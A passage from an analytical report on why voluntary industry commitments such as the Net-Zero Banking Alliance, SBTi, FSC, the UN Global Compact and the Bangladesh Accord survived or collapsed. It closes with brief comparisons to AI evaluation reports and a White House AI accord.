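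Executives may prefer to describe an exit as a business decision rather than as giving in to politicians, so the interviews could understate the political pressure. The timing suggests the pressure mattered a great deal, since the American banks began leaving the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The business motives help explain why so few banks resisted the pressure.

*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that founding members' share prices fell by an average of 2 per cent when they joined. It concludes that investors took the promise seriously and expected it to be expensive. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices, which suggests that investors no longer believed membership changed much.

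Lending records support those later doubts. Using European credit records, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found in *Business as Usual* that banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to the sectors they had targeted or increase it for renewable energy. The banks' borrowers were also no more likely to cut emissions.

Exits may also have harmed the banks that stayed. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that the share prices of those that left did not move unusually on average, but the remaining members lost value on several of the exit dates. They think investors had begun to see staying as a cost. Because the study tested many exit dates, a few could show losses by chance. If the result is sound, these departures gave the remaining members another reason to leave.

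In April 2025, while banks were still leaving, Iyer and Tan, who work for an energy think tank, predicted that the exits would damage public trust in the banks. They did not measure trust before and after. Another researcher, Truzaar Dordi, told Mongabay in *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* that banks used to point to their membership when regulators pressed them about climate change. He thought they might face regulation sooner without that defence. The experiments on American officials showed the same loss of protection from regulation, but those officials were not also under pressure from politicians who opposed the programme's goal.

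### Insurers and asset managers

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had already collapsed in much the same way. The German insurer Munich Re left in March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks" because members held so much of the insurance market. By early June, 15 insurers had left, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that only Munich Re had publicly explained its decision. Dyson (2024) links the 2023 exits to a warning from 23 Republican attorneys general that the alliance appeared to be breaking antitrust law.

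Munich Re remained in a similar alliance for asset owners, whose members held a smaller share of their market. A company that only wanted to escape its climate promises would probably have left both, so the legal concern seems to have been at least partly genuine.

Five of the eight founders of the insurers' alliance had left by the time the UN closed it in April 2024, according to ESG Dive. The UN replaced the alliance with a forum that had weaker membership requirements (Jessop, 2024, *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus*).

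The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative is harder to classify. It was still operating two years after Vanguard, one of the largest asset managers, left in late 2022, but it suspended its work on 13 January 2025, days after BlackRock left. Checking a few weeks after the two-year mark would therefore have changed its classification from survival to failure.

According to IPE, the group relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 signatories, roughly three-quarters of its peak of about 330. Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (2026) announced that more than 50 investors that hire asset managers, with $3.7 trillion between them, had urged managers to take part. The group therefore seems likely to pass all three tests in January 2027, two years after BlackRock left.

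The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative has survived with a weaker promise. Its new statement does not mention reaching net zero by 2050, and few American firms signed it, ESG Dive reports. Tara Irwin, an analyst at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, called the approach pragmatic but said membership was now more a general statement of intent than a sign of best practice, according to Investment Week's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative relaunches with 250 signatories*. Looser rules had failed to save the banking alliance, but the asset managers' clients had asked them to stay in theirs.

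### The Science Based Targets initiative

Several non-profits and the UN Global Compact set up the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) in 2015 to check whether companies' emissions targets fit the Paris climate agreement. A company announces that it will set a target and then has 24 months to submit one for approval.

Before 2023, the initiative quietly removed companies that missed this deadline from its public list, though many got extra time. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reports that the 2018 rules allowed extensions for companies that showed "good faith", and that almost every company received another 12 months in 2020. Under rules that took effect on 31 January 2023, the initiative stopped granting extensions case by case and started marking late companies "Commitment Removed" on its website.

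SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) describes the mark as a way to discourage companies from making commitments without acting on them. Existing members had six months to comply. Kaspereit notes that companies could withdraw without the mark between November 2022, when the initiative published the rules, and the end of January 2023. Some of the companies most likely to miss the deadline may therefore have avoided the mark.

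By 7 August 2023, the Science Based Targets initiative had marked the commitments of 121 companies, including Amazon, as removed, S&P Global reported. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer, protested that new requirements for farming and food companies had made the deadline impossible to meet. Another 2024 report, from edie, said 239 companies lost their net-zero commitments after a further deadline that January. Nearly 60 per cent of them still had approved near-term targets, so many had only partly failed.

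The number of companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) kept rising, from about 4,200 in 2023 to 7,200 in early 2025 and more than 10,000 in January 2026, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*. BSR's *1.5°C Targets* (2024) reports that regulations included such targets and that customers increasingly asked for them. BSR advises companies on sustainability, so it benefits from that demand, but the initiative appears to pass all three tests.

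The penalty may have done little harm because it was mild. A marked company could have the mark removed by submitting a target late. The initiative also chose which companies to remove, and it removed companies that had not yet done what they promised. The banking alliance could not choose which members it lost.

The mark applies to companies that fail to set a target, not to those that set one and then miss it. Companies dropped from the list can still benefit from having been on it. Pii-Tuulia Nikula, a New Zealand academic, told RNZ (2025) that at least one company there was still advertising an expired commitment. Kaspereit found that some companies that disappeared from the list kept describing their targets as "science-based" without mentioning the initiative.

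The initiative has lost some trust among campaigners. In December 2023 Reclaim Finance, a campaign group, accused it of weakening its standard so that banks could keep financing fossil fuels. BSR writes that controversies at the initiative in 2024 created uncertainty among companies.

Research on whether the targets reduce emissions is mixed. One study in Kaspereit's review found that companies with approved targets had emissions 4 to 15 per cent lower. Another found no evidence of a reduction after accounting for whether companies paid an outsider to check their emissions data. Companies that paid for these checks reduced their emissions relative to their size, but the checks may not be the cause, because careful companies may be more likely to hire a checker.

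### Greenpeace and the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests. On 26 March 2018 Greenpeace International, one of its early supporters, announced that it would not renew its membership. According to Working Forest, Greenpeace argued that the scheme worked in some regions but was failing where corruption was high and civil society was weak, and that it had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction".

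Greenpeace was one of the environmental groups that made the label credible, so losing it was different from losing a timber company. Its departure resembled the refusal of six health organisations to sign the British alcohol pledges in 2011, and in both cases the programme continued.

Greenpeace International did not reject the FSC label completely when it left. Greenpeace International (2018) still encouraged companies that needed new wood fibre to buy fibre that was 100 per cent FSC, provided they made extra checks. FSC (2018) replied that Greenpeace offices in Canada, the United States and New Zealand remained members. A paper company that heard about the departure would have found that Greenpeace had no better label to recommend.

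Companies also had a financial reason to stay in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), because its label lets producers charge more. The council's members vote in separate environmental, social and business chambers, which is meant to prevent any one of these interests from controlling the scheme. FSC said many other international environmental groups were still helping to shape its policies.

Some of those groups later complained that this protection had failed. In a letter published by Earthsight, they wrote that the area of certified forest had grown but that the timber industry was drowning out environmental members, which usually led to weaker standards. The growth shows that companies still wanted the label, even though environmental groups had found that their formal voting rights gave them less influence than they expected.

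Greenpeace had also asked the council to publish its audit reports, maps of certified land, and the certificates that trace wood from the forest, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace Intl ends membership with Forest Stewardship Council* (2018). The scheme already had outside audits, so the complaint was that other people could not check the auditors' work. Readers of reports by Anthropic's evaluators face a milder version of this problem, because the company can redact those reports.

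### Expulsions from the UN Global Compact

Companies that join the UN Global Compact agree to ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report each year on their progress. A company that misses a report appears on the compact's website as "non-communicating". According to CSRwire, a company that misses two in a row becomes "inactive", and after another year the compact expels it.

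The UN Global Compact expelled its first 394 companies this way in January 2008. By 2012 it had expelled 3,123, and more than 7,000 businesses remained, according to 3BL Media's *UN Global Compact Has Expelled Over 3,000 Companies* (2012). Roughly three in ten of the companies that had joined had therefore been expelled. By August 2024 the compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 16,095 names.

The expulsions limited the compact's growth. Between January and October 2015, 1,072 participants joined and the compact expelled 984 companies, according to Copenhagen Business School (2015). Vita reported that the compact had about 6,000 members after one large round of expulsions, although it hoped to reach 20,000 by the end of the decade.

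The compact passes the first two tests easily, but there is less evidence that buyers or governments rely on it. It expelled these companies for failing to file a report, not for breaking one of the ten principles, so a buyer can infer from a company's continued membership only that it has filed its reports. The compact expelled 657 companies in 2014. According to UN Global Compact (2015), the 372 removed in the second half of the year were 10 per cent of the participants due to report in that period, and 90 per cent compliance with an annual reporting requirement is a modest achievement for a programme about human rights and corruption.

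### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people, many of them garment workers. Clothing companies responded with two competing programmes. About 220 brands, most of them European, eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, according to Devex. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

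The Accord was a legally binding agreement between brands and global trade unions. An arbitrator could settle disputes between them, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?* reports that most American retailers refused to sign because of these terms and the open-ended cost. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) adds that workers' representatives had real power in running the Accord and that brands had to stop buying from unsafe factories.

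The Alliance also called its terms legally binding, but they were weaker, and the companies controlled the programme themselves. The two programmes were more alike in the factories. According to LSE, both used independent inspectors and made factories carry out repair plans. NYU Stern (2017) found that by 2017 they had together carried out 2,334 initial inspections and covered about 63 per cent of workers in export factories. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concluded that both had improved conditions in many factories, though neither had solved every problem.

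The two programmes differed more after their first five years. The Alliance closed when its term ended in 2018, while the unions and brands renewed the Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023. In 2026 the Accord, now called the International Accord, announced that it had a record 300 brands, buying from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. A separate local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has run the inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020, according to the International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

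When the contract ends, a brand can decline to sign the next one. Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not sign the agreement there when it came up for renewal in 2026. In *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*, the union federation IndustriALL named those two and called the refusals "completely unacceptable". A fixed term makes refusals easy to see, because everyone knows when a brand has to decide. The banks, by contrast, could leave at any time, and each could wait to see what its rivals did.

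The Accord has never lost a large share of its members at once, which is what ended the banking alliance. Its binding contract may have kept them from leaving. But companies that disliked such contracts had refused to join, so the brands that did join were more willing to stay.

### Which features match survival

The table compares the six programmes. A dash marks a feature that the sources in the last row do not settle.

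| Feature | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Science Based Targets initiative | Forest Stewardship Council | UN Global Compact | Accord | Bangladesh Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Closed | Survived | Survived | Survived, but reliance by buyers unclear | Renewed three times | Ended with its five-year term |
| Third-party verification | Banks reported on themselves | Yes, of targets | Yes | Companies report on themselves | Yes | Yes |
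| Sanctions | Comply or explain, until 2025 | Public mark | – | Public expulsion | Brands must drop unsafe factories | Enforced repair plans |
| Binding contract | No | No | – | No | Yes | Weaker terms |
| Governance shared with outsiders | Bank-led, though the UN convened it | Yes, non-profits | Yes, environmental and social groups | Yes, the UN | Yes, unions | No |
| Private benefit from membership | Reputation, until criticism grew | Meets customers' requests | Higher prices | – | – | – |
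| Public backstop | None; some officials attacked it | Regulations include similar targets | – | – | Courts | – |
| Staged compliance | 18 months to set targets | 24 months, with late entry | – | Two public warnings | Repair plans | Repair plans |
| Sources | Levy and Kaplan; Iyer and Tan; UNEP FI; Leasing Life | Kaspereit; BSR | FSC; Working Forest; Business & Human Rights Resource Centre | CSRwire; Copenhagen Business School | Anner; LSE; Dollars & Sense | LSE; Dollars & Sense |

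Programmes can survive without a binding contract, as the targets initiative and the Global Compact have, and without third-party verification, which the Global Compact lacks. Letting members comply in stages does not distinguish the programmes that survived, because the banking alliance also gave its members time.

Whether a programme lasted correlates best with shared governance. Outsiders have a large role in all four programmes that lasted, while companies controlled the two that ended. This may be because companies that share control cannot weaken or close a programme on their own. The banks could vote to weaken rules they found inconvenient, and then to close their alliance. Companies with approved climate targets cannot vote to close the targets initiative, and the brands could not rewrite the Accord without the unions.

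What a company loses by leaving probably matters too. A paper producer that leaves the forest scheme loses a label that lets it charge more. A bank that left the alliance could still use its guidance for free and no longer faced a legal risk. BlackRock told clients that leaving the asset managers' group would not change how it managed their money, because membership had never affected it.

With so few programmes, one feature could match the outcomes by luck. Leave out the Bangladesh Alliance, which ended on schedule, and suppose that a coin toss decided whether each of the other five programmes had each feature. A given feature would then match all five outcomes with a probability of 1/32. The chance that at least one of the seven features would do so is:

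1 − (31/32)⁷ ≈ 20%

This is only a rough guide, because the real features are not independent coin tosses and several cells are blank. It still shows why the reasons behind a match matter more than the match itself.

The programmes also lost members in very different circumstances. The targets initiative and the Global Compact removed companies that had failed to meet a requirement, which could make the remaining members look better. The forest scheme lost a critic that had no better label to recommend. Only the banking alliance lost its largest members while public officials were threatening those that stayed. The Accord might also have struggled if American states had accused clothing brands of running a cartel.

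The White House accord on AI has several of the banking alliance's weaknesses, including the risk of antitrust lawsuits, and it has so few signatories that a single exit would matter. But the federal government sponsors the accord, so a company that left would risk offending officials instead of pleasing them.

### Programmes that disappear unnoticed

All of these programmes were prominent enough for journalists to write about them when members left. A small trade association that drops its environmental code after two members resign may leave only a dead web page. Outside governance protects programmes better than the table suggests if such obscure programmes usually lacked it, and less well if they often had it.

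The same gap exists in programmes that survive. Kaspereit collected 1,379 old copies of the targets initiative's public list from the Internet Archive to find out which companies had dropped their commitments before 2023. He estimates that a researcher who used only the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years.
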